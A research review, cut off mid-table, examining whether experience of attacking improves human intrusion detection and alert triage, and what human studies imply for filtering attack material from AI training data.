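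*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) looked for errors of judgement in people attacking a practice website. It recruited 22 university students, all with experience of hacking contests or web security, and analysed data from 17 of them. It had no comparison group without this experience, so it cannot show whether hacking makes people better or worse at detecting flaws.

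In a small example from Fulton and colleagues' contest, one team learned to recognize a flaw by defending its own code against an attack. The team had misunderstood what should happen when a chain of permissions was broken. After rivals exploited the error and the team repaired it, the students began testing other programs for the same flaw. Talent alone cannot explain this improvement, because it happened within the same team.

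## Recognizing intrusions in laboratory experiments

Unlike a code reviewer, a person watching a network sees events arrive one after another, most of them innocent, and has to decide whether together they amount to a break-in. Many organizations use an intrusion detection system (IDS), software that checks network traffic and computer logs and raises an alarm when something looks suspicious.

Researchers have published few experiments on how well people recognize intrusions. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which offers other researchers a platform for running such experiments, gives several reasons. Security professionals are hard to recruit because their work is sensitive. Datasets of attacks often contain raw recordings of traffic, while analysts work from the output of their tools. Teaching volunteers to use a real monitoring system would take too long, so experimenters usually build a much simpler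 one.

### Twenty events, one every ten seconds

*Effects of cyber security knowledge on attack detection* (Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, 2015) compared how people with and without security knowledge detected attacks using a simplified intrusion detection system (IDS) monitoring a small network. Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), describes the method. Participants first answered questions about networks and information security. They then watched sequences of 20 network events, with a new event appearing every ten seconds, and decided whether each sequence was an attack.

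In four of the five scenarios, an intruder defaced a website, ran a sniffer, stole confidential data or launched a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system so that its users cannot reach it. The fifth contained no attack.

People who knew more about security recognized more of the malicious events and mislabelled fewer of the harmless ones. Greater suspicion alone would not produce both results, so they are stronger evidence of skill than most of the code-review experiments provide. Knowledgeable participants could also tell types of attack apart, which novices could not.

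Knowledge helped less when people had to judge the whole sequence. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that people also need to know the particular network they are watching.

### A second study with inconsistent numbers

*Comparing the influence of cybersecurity knowledge on attack detection* (Saeed, 2024) used the 2015 questionnaire and a very similar task. The paper reports 75 participants, of whom 35 were students at Al Neelain University in Sudan and 40 were security professionals. Seven of the 20 events in a sequence were malicious.

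| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events flagged (hit rate) | 44% | 55% |
| Harmless events flagged (false alarm rate) | 18% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Response bias (c), calculated from these rates | +0.53 | +0.46 |

On average, a professional would catch 3.9 of the seven malicious events and wrongly flag 2.0 of the 13 harmless ones, while a student would catch 3.1 and wrongly flag 2.3. The two groups were about equally reluctant to raise an alarm, so the professionals did better because they judged the events more accurately, though they still missed nearly half of the malicious ones.

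These figures seem to support the 2015 result, but it is doubtful whether the groups can be compared. The students watched ten scenarios in a university computer room, while the professionals watched three online. The students therefore had more practice, but also more time to get tired.

The scenarios may not have been equally hard either. According to the paper's abstract, students saw phishing, malware and denial-of-service attacks, while professionals saw "three complex scenarios" involving long-term intrusions and previously unknown flaws. If so, the 44% and 55% are not directly comparable. But the results section contradicts the abstract by comparing both groups on the same types of attack, with names that match the 2015 scenarios.

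The number of events is also wrong. Thirty-five students watching ten scenarios of 20 events would make 7,000 judgements, and 40 professionals watching three would make 2,400, but Saeed reports 11,000 and 1,200. Those totals would fit 55 students and 20 professionals, who also add up to 75. Saeed also says that 36% of the students knew what a denial-of-service attack was. That is impossible with 35 students (12 would be 34% and 13 would be 37%) but would be right for 20 out of 55.

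Saeed reports that the professionals finished in 25 minutes and the students in 60, and attributes the difference to the professionals' expertise. But the students had more than three times as many scenarios. If everyone spent ten minutes on the questionnaire, both groups would have taken five minutes per scenario. Roden gives the same two times for the 2015 experiment.

Even if the rates are correct, they are less certain than they appear, because Saeed's tests treat every event as separate evidence although one professional judged up to 60 events. If there were 20 professionals and 55 students, the 11-point gap in hit rates has a margin of error of very roughly 8 to 15 points, depending on how consistent each person was across scenarios.

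The paper therefore adds little independent support to the 2015 finding. Its hit and false alarm rates are useful mainly for showing how the task works.

### Why recognizing single events was not enough

Saeed found no difference between professionals' and students' verdicts, although the professionals' better judgements about single events should have made their verdicts more accurate. Suppose half of all sequences are attacks, and people judge each event independently and declare an attack once they have flagged five events. With the rates in the table, professionals would be right about 80% of the time and students about 70%.

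The professionals may have wanted more evidence before declaring an attack. Students spotted fewer malicious events, but they were quicker to declare an attack after correctly spotting only a few, which would have made up for the difference.

A single innocent explanation can also account for many suspicious events. Saeed lists the example of a web server running ftpd, a program for transferring files, and suggests that experts could see such activity as either a breach or legitimate maintenance. If an administrator is updating the website, the file transfer, the extra traffic and the new programs may all be harmless. Recognizing that an intruder might do each of these things does not help much in deciding between the two explanations.

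Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a defender has to know:

odds of an attack after the event = odds before × (chance of the event during an attack / chance of the event on a normal day)

Suppose the odds of an attack on a given day are 1 to 100, and intruders transfer files in 80% of attacks. If a company's administrators transfer files on 40% of normal days, seeing a transfer only doubles the odds of an attack, to a probability of about 2%. If they transfer files on 1% of normal days, seeing a transfer raises the odds 80-fold, to a probability of about 44%.

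Practice at attacking could help with the numerator of this fraction but not the denominator. Roden explains that analysts learn what is normal by working on one network over time, partly by adjusting the IDS until it stops flagging legitimate users, and that they find this knowledge hard to put into words.

The 2015 experiment is weaker evidence for the importance of local knowledge than later summaries suggest. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes it as showing that knowledge of the specific network affected accuracy more than general expertise did. But the 2015 researchers had invented the network, so no participant had worked on it before. The need for local knowledge could plausibly explain why security knowledge helped so little with the verdicts. Researchers could test this directly by letting half of the participants first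 study a few weeks of the network's normal activity.

### Putting local knowledge on paper

Roden ran his own experiment, in which everyone received some of this missing knowledge. Most of the 51 participants were students from two university courses, one on web page development and one on information security. They played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss alerts about "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two distant places within a short time, such as Seattle and then New York half an hour later. One of the logins could be a thief's, or the user could be connecting through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a person appear to be somewhere else.

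Participants had a "Security Playbook" that listed typical travel times between the cities and how worrying a login from each place should be. Roden also took them through practice alerts and explained how he would reason about each one.

For one group, half of the alerts were false, and for the other, 96% were. The first group escalated around 90% of the real threats, and the second escalated almost all of them. Both groups correctly dismissed about the same share of the false alerts.

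These hit rates are impressive for people with so little experience, and they suggest that an organization can write down at least some of what its analysts know. However, Roden invented the alerts and decided the correct answers, so he was partly measuring how well people had learned to reason as he did. He also designed one alert to be an obvious threat and showed it to everyone. That alert would have had a large effect on the second group's hit rate, because only one in 25 of that group's alerts was real.

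Every participant had the playbook, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. Expertise also seemed to affect performance, but Roden had too little data to say by how much.

### Seeing more attacks during training

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes an experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012) in which participants judged whether simulated IDS alarms were real threats. During training, 52% of the alarms were real for some participants and 12% were real for the others. Everyone then judged a new set in which 32% were real.

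The people who had seen more real threats in training had a higher hit rate and a lower false alarm rate, so the training seems to have improved their judgement. One likely reason is that they had more than four times as many real threats to learn from per 100 alarms.

This supports the idea that defenders benefit from exposure to attacks, but the participants only looked at the attacks' effects on an IDS and did not carry any out. Watching attacks from the defender's side may even prepare people better for this job than carrying them out, because it shows them what they will see at work.

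Ordinary work gives analysts few examples of attacks. Roden estimates that less than 0.1% of the events on a modest network involve anything malicious. He also describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 people each checked 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. People were worse at detecting attacks when attacks were rarer. Training that contains many attacks could give analysts experience that their jobs do not. However, nearly a third of the alarms in the final test by Dutt and colleagues were real, so the test does not show whether the benefit would last when almost every alarm is false.

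Defenders also need to recognize attacks that were not in their training. In a companion experiment, *Training for the Unknown*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez again used a simplified IDS, this time to study how feedback during training affects how well people detect them. They were particularly interested in zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. They argue that detailed, prompt feedback helps people work out which features of an event matter and form rules from them.

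Feedback might explain some of the benefit that people attribute to hacking. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit worked, while an analyst who dismisses a real intrusion as harmless may not find out for months, if ever. But a simulated IDS can correct a trainee's mistakes immediately without teaching them to attack. Its feedback would also be more relevant, because a successful exploit does not show the hacker what the attack looked like to the people watching the network.

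### Following an attack through several stages

Real intruders often work in stages, so defenders have to do more than notice one stage. In *SAIBERSOC* (2020), 63 groups of students monitored a simulated security operations center into which researchers had injected two attack scenarios. Each group could submit up to five incident reports. The groups submitted 162 reports, but only 48 (30%) described one of the injected attacks. If every group had reported both attacks, there would have been 126 such reports.

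Not all of the other 114 reports were necessarily false alarms, because students may have noticed something else worth reporting. But most groups missed at least one of the attacks they were supposed to find.

The researchers gave each group one of two SOC configurations, called GOODSOC and BADSOC. Groups with GOODSOC submitted significantly more reports, an average of 2.9 compared with 2.3. A slightly larger share of their reports described the injected attacks (33% compared with 26%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. GOODSOC may have made students more willing to report things without making them much better at choosing what to report.

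An experiment with professionals found a clearer advantage for experts. In *Human-Centric Approach to Cyber Threat Identification* (Lugo, Juozapavicius and colleagues, 2025), 49 security professionals completed a game-like questionnaire about a data breach that ended in ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays. According to *Your Best Analyst vs. Your Average One*, a summary of the experiment by the security company Cisoteria, people with specialized education and long experience identified more of the attack and better understood how its parts were connected.

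People who took more steps to investigate also did better, and so did people who wrote longer reports. Calling a colleague for help was not associated with a better grade. People who reported the incident before gathering enough information consistently failed to identify the whole attack.

Some of this is nearly circular. Someone who has found four stages of an attack has more to write about than someone who has found one, and nobody can find evidence without taking the steps that reveal it. So telling analysts to write longer reports might achieve nothing. Advising them to keep investigating is more useful, although persistence may itself result from expertise, since an expert knows better what else to look for.

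The professionals' confidence was not significantly related to how well they did, though an experiment with 49 people could easily miss a weak link.

Experts had an advantage here that they lacked in the 2015 experiment, because ransomware attacks follow a fairly standard order. Intruders get in, gain more control over the system and then lock the files, so someone who has read about a few such attacks knows what to look for next. Security knowledge may therefore help more with reconstructing an attack that has clearly happened than with deciding whether ambiguous events are an attack.

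### What made someone an expert

These experiments use "expert" to mean different things.

| Experiment | Basis for calling someone an expert |
|---|---|
| Ben-Asher and Gonzalez | Knowledge of networks and security, both theoretical and practical |
| Saeed | A job in security, with a questionnaire to confirm greater knowledge |
| Roden | Knowledge of networks, familiarity with IDSs and years of network experience |
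| Lugo and colleagues, as described by Cisoteria | Specialized education and long experience |

None of the four studies defines an expert as someone who has practised attacking. A penetration tester would probably qualify in all four, but so would a network administrator who had studied attacks carefully and never tried one. The experts' better performance is therefore evidence that security knowledge or years in the job help, but the studies can't separate out any contribution from experience of attacking.

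Job titles don't reliably show how much practice people have had, even at defending. About 80% of Saeed's professionals had dealt with at least one security incident and 60% used an IDS monthly, but monitoring one was not part of their regular work. Some may have been experts in security but close to beginners at this task.

Researchers have started to measure different kinds of expertise separately. *How It's Made* (2026) describes an experiment on how people write detection rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection system. The participants were students and three experts from a security operations center who had years of experience detecting incidents. Because people's ratings of their own experience can be unreliable, the researchers used factual questions to test everyone's knowledge of network protocols and offensive security. One question, for example, was about how a protocol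 keeps data in the right order. They also asked how often participants took part in hacking contests.

Researchers can use these measures to test whether regular contestants do better than other people with the same knowledge. Three experts are too few to test this among professionals, so the comparison would have to be among the students. Self-selection could still explain any difference between contestants and other students.

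## Alert triage in working security teams

Analysts in a working security operations center usually start with a brief warning and have to find the facts themselves, whereas volunteers in laboratory experiments are shown every event.

### From warning to verdict

Many SOCs divide the work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts first, tier 2 analysts investigate those that look serious, and tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and examine compromised machines, according to the research review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

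*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 work as experienced by two doctoral students on the research team. During a 14-month study, they worked as analysts in a large university's SOC and built an AI assistant for their colleagues, most of whom were also students.

Suppose a detection system warns that a device on the campus network has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst first looks the address up in threat intelligence services, which collect reports of malicious addresses and files. She then searches the university's logs to find which device contacted it. The logs identify the device only by a temporary network address, so she uses a third tool to find out which machine held that address at that moment, and a fourth to find out whose machine it is. She can then decide whether the event was harmless. Finally, she writes a report,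 with screenshots as evidence, and closes the alert or escalates it.

Each lookup depends on the result of the one before, and the tools don't share data. Analysts therefore spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making decisions about alerts. One analyst estimated that an ordinary alert took about 15 minutes by hand and an unfamiliar one up to an hour.

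Experience of attacking systems would not make these lookups quicker. It might help an analyst choose what to look up, but the university's analysts reached the same conclusions in different ways. Some checked every external address first, while others identified the device first and stopped if they found an innocent explanation, such as a routine software update.

### Knowing the organization

*Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that analysts need. Domain expertise is knowledge of networking and security, which analysts can take from one employer to the next. Situated expertise is knowledge of a particular organization's systems, which analysts must update as those systems change.

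A companion paper, *Supporting intrusion detection work practice* (2009), drew on interviews with 11 people who monitored networks, two group discussions, a year of following a mailing list and a survey of 54 more analysts. All the interviewees stressed how important it was to know their own network, and they kept almost all of this knowledge in their heads. One said, "I can tell if something's going on, I know the network."

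The paper describes a day in the life of an imaginary analyst, assembled from real events. He dismisses attacks on a web server because he knows the target machine doesn't run one, which takes situated expertise. Later he notices two hours are missing from an email server's log and realizes an intruder erased them, which takes domain expertise. A former attacker might spot the gap sooner, but Mink's defence students also practised looking for traces of a break-in.

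Banstola and colleagues found a clear example of local knowledge when they compared their assistant's verdicts with the analysts'. The assistant called 40 of 108 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 occurred because a device had contacted the kind of web address that Cloudflare, an internet company, gives to its tunnels. These tunnels let outsiders reach a program running on someone's own computer, which either an intruder or a student with a hobby project might want. The analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on a network full of students' own devices, but the assistant couldn't have learned this from any of its tools.

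Ben-Asher and Gonzalez thought their laboratory participants lacked this knowledge. A penetration tester who joined the university's SOC would lack it too, even if they had used many tunnels in attacks. However, nobody independent rechecked the 15 alerts. Local knowledge makes analysts faster, but it can also lead them to dismiss a real attack, because an intruder who used a tunnel on that network would look much like a student.

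Experience of attacking might have helped more in some of the seven cases where the assistant called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear error by the assistant and the other six matters of judgement. Five of the six turned on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against a warning that its traffic matched a known attack. A former attacker might give the reputation little weight, because attackers can rent servers from the same companies as everyone else. But in four of the cases the analysts closed the alerts because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. By "harmless" they meant that the alert needed no action, whether or not there had been an attack.

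### Attacks that analysts never hear about

When an analyst escalates an alert, a colleague investigates it and can report back, but usually nobody looks again at an alert the analyst closes. Analysts can therefore learn about their false alarms much more easily than about the attacks they missed, which might gradually make them more willing to close alerts.

Analysts also see very few real attacks. *True attacks, attack attempts, or benign triggers* examined 115 million alerts that one SOC recorded between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were associated with true attacks, and the SOC knew of 11 successful attacks in that period. If ten analysts had shared the work equally, each would have seen a successful attack about once every three and a half years.

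Security teams often learn of a missed attack late and from outsiders, if they learn of it at all. In 52% of the 2025 cases that Mandiant, Google's breach-investigation business, investigated, the victims found the first evidence themselves. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers did in the other 14%, often by demanding a ransom. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, long enough for an analyst who spends 15 minutes on each alert to close hundreds of others. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody discovered.

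Some attacks never produce an alert. Several of the analysts whom Goodall and colleagues interviewed had switched off detection rules to keep the number of alerts manageable, knowing they were probably missing attacks as a result. Another said that, as far as he knew, none of his alerts had ever come from a real break-in. Years of such work can teach analysts to recognize normal traffic without showing them the attacks they missed. This may be one reason long service is a poor guide to skill.

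SOCs can create some of the missing feedback by planting attacks, as *SAIBERSOC* did, because whoever plants an attack knows what the analysts should have found. *SAIBERSOC* suggests that SOCs could use planted attacks to monitor their performance continuously, and that researchers could use them to compare analysts with different experience and training. Penetration testers can also provide this feedback if they later show the analysts what traces they left, and the analysts don't have to carry out any attacks themselves.

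### Three analysts and the same 2,000 alerts

*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) mainly compared machine-learning methods for choosing which alerts analysts should see, using records from an Indonesian telecommunications company with more than 100 million subscribers. As a check, four of the company's analysts reviewed old alerts and marked each one "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info". They made 13,798 decisions without seeing the models' scores or the verdicts already on record.

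Three of the four reviewed the same queue of 2,000 alerts, drawn at random from those that two of the models had not ranked near the top. The last column below is calculated from the other figures in the paper.

| | Share of all alerts escalated | Share of recorded threats escalated | Share of recorded harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 62.2% | 99.9% | 25% |
| Analyst 2 | 17.2% | 4.8% | 29% |
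| Analyst 3 | 24.2% | 25.1% | 23% |

Ghifiardi and Rachman measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If Analysts 1 and 2 had each picked alerts to escalate at random, at the rates in the table, both would have escalated 10.7% of the alerts (0.622 × 0.172) and both would have left 31.3% unescalated (0.378 × 0.828), so they would have agreed on 42%. If they had actually agreed on 71%, κ would be (0.71 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or 0.5. Analysts 2 and 3 would have agreed on 67% by chance, because each left most alerts unescalated.

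The mean κ for the three pairs was −0.021, so the analysts agreed no more than if they had picked at random.

Different thresholds for raising the alarm cannot fully explain this. If all three had ranked the alerts in the same order of suspicion and differed only in how far down the list they escalated, the mean κ would have been about 0.45. They must also have found different alerts suspicious. (This calculation treats "needs more info" as a decision not to escalate. Ghifiardi and Rachman do not report how often analysts chose it, and some of the disagreement may come from how they used it.)

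Pairs of analysts agreed more closely on two queues that the models had selected, with κ values of 0.588 and 0.422. How much this team's analysts agree therefore depends on which alerts they have to judge.

Each session also lasted only about 45 minutes. For a queue of 2,000 alerts, that leaves about 1.35 seconds per alert, which is too little time to look up an address, a device and its owner. The analysts probably sorted the alerts into types and gave each type a single verdict, so a few differences in their rules could have produced hundreds of disagreements. The study shows that colleagues can apply very different rules when they judge alerts at a glance, but they might agree more if they had 15 minutes for each one.

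### Measuring accuracy when analysts disagree

The table seems to show that Analyst 1 was excellent and Analyst 2 very poor. Analyst 2 escalated only 5% of the recorded threats but 29% of the harmless alerts, which is worse than guessing. This is very unlikely to happen by accident over 2,000 alerts, so Analyst 2 was presumably following a rule that conflicted with the recorded verdicts.

Those verdicts came from analysts who had handled the alerts earlier, so "accuracy" here means agreement with colleagues. If the earlier analysts disagreed as much as these three, the recorded answer depended largely on which analyst handled the alert.

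The records are also inconsistent. Ghifiardi and Rachman say that every alert in another queue, made up of alerts chosen because two models agreed on them, was a real threat. Yet when they score an analyst on that queue, they count only 39.6% of the alerts as threats. The accuracy figures deserve little weight because of this contradiction. The escalation rates and κ are more reliable because they do not depend on the recorded verdicts.

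Unreliable recorded answers can hide a real link between experience and skill. Suppose a veteran judges 90% of alerts correctly and a beginner 70%, but only 70% of the recorded answers are right, and the errors in them are unrelated to the analysts' errors. The veteran matches the recorded answer 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and the beginner 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The 20-point gap shrinks to eight. If the recorded answers were right only half the time, the gap would disappear.

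The errors could also produce an apparent link where none exists. Long-serving analysts may have recorded many of the old verdicts or trained the people who did, so they would score well for following the team's habits even when those habits were wrong. A newcomer with a hacking background would be marked wrong for correctly spotting an attack that the team always dismissed.

The Indonesian data cannot show either effect, because Ghifiardi and Rachman do not report how experienced their analysts were. Even if they had, there were only four analysts, so the correlation between experience and accuracy would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

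### Microsoft's phishing trial

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into giving away a password or opening something harmful. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) avoided some of the problem with recorded verdicts by having expert graders and security researchers examine 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The reviewers judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless.

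Bono then randomly assigned 167 security analysts from outside the company to three groups and asked each analyst to judge 25 emails. A control group of 52 got the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's AI agent, with the emails it had classified as malicious first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order as the second group but weren't told that an AI agent had arranged them.

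According to the trial's headline result, the agent made analysts' verdicts 77% more accurate. Bono measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) with recall (another name for the hit rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F1 score was 0.53 in the control group and 0.93 for analysts who saw the agent's verdicts. The 77% improvement is relative to the control group's score, not 77 more emails judged correctly out of every 100.

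The headline figure also includes a lot of the agent's own work. Microsoft's product automatically closes the emails it judges harmless. The analysts in the trial judged all 25 emails, but Bono calculated the figure by replacing their answers on the emails the agent had judged harmless with the agent's answers. The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so in this calculation the analysts could not raise a false alarm and their precision was bound to be 100%, compared with 42% in the control group. The agent alone would have had a perfect F1 score.

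Bono also altered some of the agent's verdicts to estimate the effect of a less accurate agent. With an agent at 80% precision and recall, which he says is close to Microsoft's own measurements on large samples, F1 improved by 48%, but recall was no better than in the control group. The 48% is probably a better guide to what customers could expect.

Microsoft has an interest in the result because it employs Bono and sells the agent, and the paper leads with the more flattering figure. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups far more trustworthy than a customer testimonial, and Bono also published an unwelcome finding, which shows that analysts can repeat the agent's mistakes. When the agent labelled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict also missed the email, compared with 17% of the control group. Bono takes this as a reason not to make analysts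 recheck emails that the agent has cleared.

### Whether experience changed the result

Forty-four analysts reported less than a year of experience in the job, 65 reported between one and three years, and 58 reported more than three. Bono accounted for these differences when he estimated the agent's effect, but he does not report whether the agent helped beginners more or less than veterans. The trial was also poorly suited to testing this, because only 11 of the analysts with less than a year's experience saw the agent's verdicts.

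The least experienced analysts had higher recall, by eight or nine percentage points. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on phishing reports. That would fit the results from code review, where practice close to the task mattered more than years in the profession. But he does not give false alarm rates by experience, so the beginners may just have flagged more emails. The payment scheme encouraged this by awarding four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and only one for a harmless email.

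Two searches of a large online archive of research papers found no triage study that recorded whether analysts had worked as penetration testers or on a red team, a group that attacks its own organization to test its defences. Such a study may exist elsewhere. Bono recorded only how many years each person had worked as an analyst, so even his trial cannot show whether former attackers were better at triage.

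Researchers could easily add a question about penetration testing to a trial like Bono's, but there might be too few analysts with that experience to show whether it helps. If one analyst in ten had done such work, a trial of 167 people would include about 17 of them. It would have an 80% chance of detecting their advantage only if that were at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Researchers would do better to recruit former attackers deliberately and compare them with analysts who had spent as long in similar jobs. They would also need to test everyone on a network that none of them already knew.

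## What the human findings can and cannot say about AI models

Leaving attack material out of a model's training data is one way to make the model less useful to criminals. People who believe that defenders need to know how to attack would expect this to make the model a worse defender too. Getting from that belief about people to a conclusion about models takes four steps:

1. Practice at attacking makes people better at finding flaws or intruders.
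2. They improve because of something they learn while attacking, and a model can learn the same thing from attack material.
3. The model would not learn it from the rest of its training data.
4. Without it, the model would do noticeably worse at the defensive work people want from it.

The human studies have not established that experience of attacking helps people defend, let alone that it helps AI models. Mink's teaching experiment was too small to settle the question, and the studies of experienced professionals did not separate the effect of practice at attacking from that of knowledge of attacks.

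Likewise, even if hacking experience did nothing for human defenders, a model might still benefit from exploit code, because it can read far more such code than any person could.

### Reading about attacks and practising them

"Attack material" can mean descriptions of attacks, exploit code, or exercises in which a model tries to break into something and its training rewards success. Descriptions give a model something like security knowledge, and the exercises are the closest it gets to offensive experience. For example, *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes running exploits and reproducing vulnerabilities in isolated environments to produce training data that the researchers have checked by execution.

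Exploit code falls somewhere between the two, because it records the result of someone's practice but usually not the practice itself. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that public text rarely includes the 15 failed inputs that preceded the working one, and puts the ratio of failures to successes at 49 to 1. If hackers learn mainly from their failures, removing published exploits might weaken a model only a little, and removing the exercises might weaken it much more.

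No person has the background of a model that has read widely about attacks but seen no exploit code. Someone who learns about SQL injection from a textbook sees an example that is itself a working one-line exploit. Filtering out every exploit of this kind would also remove much of the explanation. A filter could more easily remove a long program that attacks the Linux kernel and keep a description of the flaw, but a model that programs well might be able to write the exploit from that description.

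Models can also use exploits to check whether a suspected vulnerability is real. A model can try to exploit the vulnerability in an isolated copy of the program and drop the suspicion if the attempt fails. This would reduce false alarms. The Maryland contests used a similar check, accepting a bug report only if it came with a test that made the program fail. Human reviewers can also test their suspicions this way, but it takes them much longer. Removing exploit material could therefore make a model a worse defender even if it still noticed every suspicious line.

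### Findings about the task

Some of the human results probably depend more on the task than on who does it. In the Zurich experiment, reviewers found the famous flaw, SQL injection, about three times as often as the negative-number flaw. A model's training data will include many tutorials on SQL injection, so removing long exploits from the data would leave most of that knowledge intact. If exploit code helps models detect flaws, it should help most with flaws that few people have written about. However, a flaw that is obscure to a Java programmer may be familiar to a model trained on millions of programs.

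The rarity of attacks also matters to any detector, whether human or machine. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, give the standard formula for the threshold that minimizes the total cost of errors. With suspicion measured in standard deviations, it is:

best threshold = midpoint between the two averages + ln(η) / d′

η = (cost of a false alarm × share of harmless items) / (cost of a miss × share of attacks)

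Suppose a detector has a d′ of 2, and missing an attack costs 100 times as much as a false alarm.

| | Half of items are attacks | One item in 10,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| η | 0.01 | 100 |
| Best threshold, relative to the midpoint | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Attacks flagged | 99.95% | 10% |
| Harmless items flagged | 90% | 0.05% |

The detector is equally skilled in both cases, but when attacks are rare it should let nine out of ten of them pass, because catching more would cause too many false alarms. A model trained on data full of attacks might set its threshold far too low for ordinary work, as a person might after a week of hacking exercises. Developers could correct this by raising the threshold, without changing the training data.

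Local context should also matter as much for models as for people. The AI assistant at Banstola and colleagues' university had no information showing that tunnels were ordinary on a student network. A sentence in its instructions might have supplied this, whereas training on more exploit code would not have.

### Findings about careers and attention

Other findings result from how people choose jobs and pay attention, and these are much less likely to apply to models. People who become hackers may have been curious and stubborn beforehand, which makes it hard to tell what hacking taught them. A model does not choose its training data, so researchers can train two otherwise identical models on different data. Comparing models from two companies would bring the problem back, because those models, like experts and novices, differ in nearly everything.

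Fatigue may be one reason why the busiest Chromium OS reviewers missed more defects. A model can start each review with no memory of earlier ones, so this finding may not apply to models.

People also forget to look for security problems, and in the second Zurich experiment a short instruction to look for them tripled the share who found a flaw. A company can include that instruction in every request to a model. If hacking experience helps mainly by keeping people thinking about attackers, models might get the same benefit from the instruction. But a model without it may overlook flaws too, so researchers comparing models have to give them all the same wording.

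### People and machines judging the same malware

One experiment gives direct evidence on whether machines detect attacks the way people do. In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) asked 110 people to judge the same 20 Windows files, 11 malicious and nine harmless. The 38 experts mostly worked in the security industry and had at least a year's experience of malware analysis. The 72 novices were students with some training but no years of experience, including beginners at hacking contests.

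Participants read reports on what each file contained and what it did when it ran on an isolated machine. Each report started blank, and participants could reveal any of 15 kinds of evidence, such as network traffic or the file's digital signature. They gave up a point for each kind they revealed, so their choices show which evidence they thought was worth having.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
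| Files judged correctly, of 20 | 13.7 | 16.1 |
| Malicious files recognized (hit rate) | 75% | 85% |
| Harmless files called malicious (false alarm rate) | 43% | 26% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Response bias (c), calculated from these rates | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Average time | 44.5 minutes | 29 minutes |

The experts' d′ was about twice the novices', and both groups were about equally ready to call a file malicious, so the experts really were better judges. (The novices' published errors on the two kinds of file add up to slightly more than their published total, so their d′ is approximate.)

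To the researchers' surprise, experts and novices looked at much the same evidence. Both relied most on network traffic, antivirus verdicts, running processes, changes to files and the digital signature. The experts were better at interpreting it. WinDirStat, a harmless program that shows what is filling up a disk, came with five false antivirus detections. It read many files, as ransomware does, but wrote to none. Of the people who looked at the detections, 23 of 28 experts still judged the program harmless, compared with 20 of 61 novices.

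Expertise did not always help. Most experts were wrong about three of the files, and novices did better on two of those. One of the three was a harmless shortcut program that the researchers had written. It intercepted keystrokes using the same technique as some malware that records passwords.

Years of experience did not correlate significantly with performance, but the five people with ten or more years averaged 17.6 correct answers, well above the expert average. There may be a link that a sample of 38 experts was too small to detect.

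Aonzo and colleagues also trained two machine-learning classifiers on 21,944 reports, half of them about malware. The classifiers could not use antivirus verdicts, because the researchers had used those to label the training files. Given all the other evidence, the classifiers did about as well as the average expert.

The classifiers and the people used different evidence. The most important feature for the classifiers was the list of resources stored in a file, such as icons and menus, which people ranked last and almost never looked at. The classifiers did worse than random guessing when the researchers gave them only the evidence that experts had chosen to see.

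The classifiers had learned from complete reports, so part of that collapse may have come simply from evidence being missing. The malicious and harmless training files also came from different collections, so the icons may have helped the classifiers tell the collections apart. Even so, the classifiers matched experts on these 20 files without relying on the same evidence. What a machine needs to learn may therefore differ from what human experts need to know. The difference might be smaller for language models, which learn from people's explanations as well as from examples.

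The classifiers had never carried out an attack, which counts against the idea that any good detector must be able to carry one out. But their training did require attack material, since half of the data recorded what real malware did. A developer who removed everything connected with attacks from a model's training data would remove such records along with the exploits.

### A comparison with people who did not take the test

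The reliability of a claim that a model defends as well as people depends on the human figures behind it. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tested an AI agent on 794 security incidents. They replayed attacks from past incidents in purpose-built cloud accounts and added harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as unusual but legitimate administrator work.

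| | AI agent | Human analysts |
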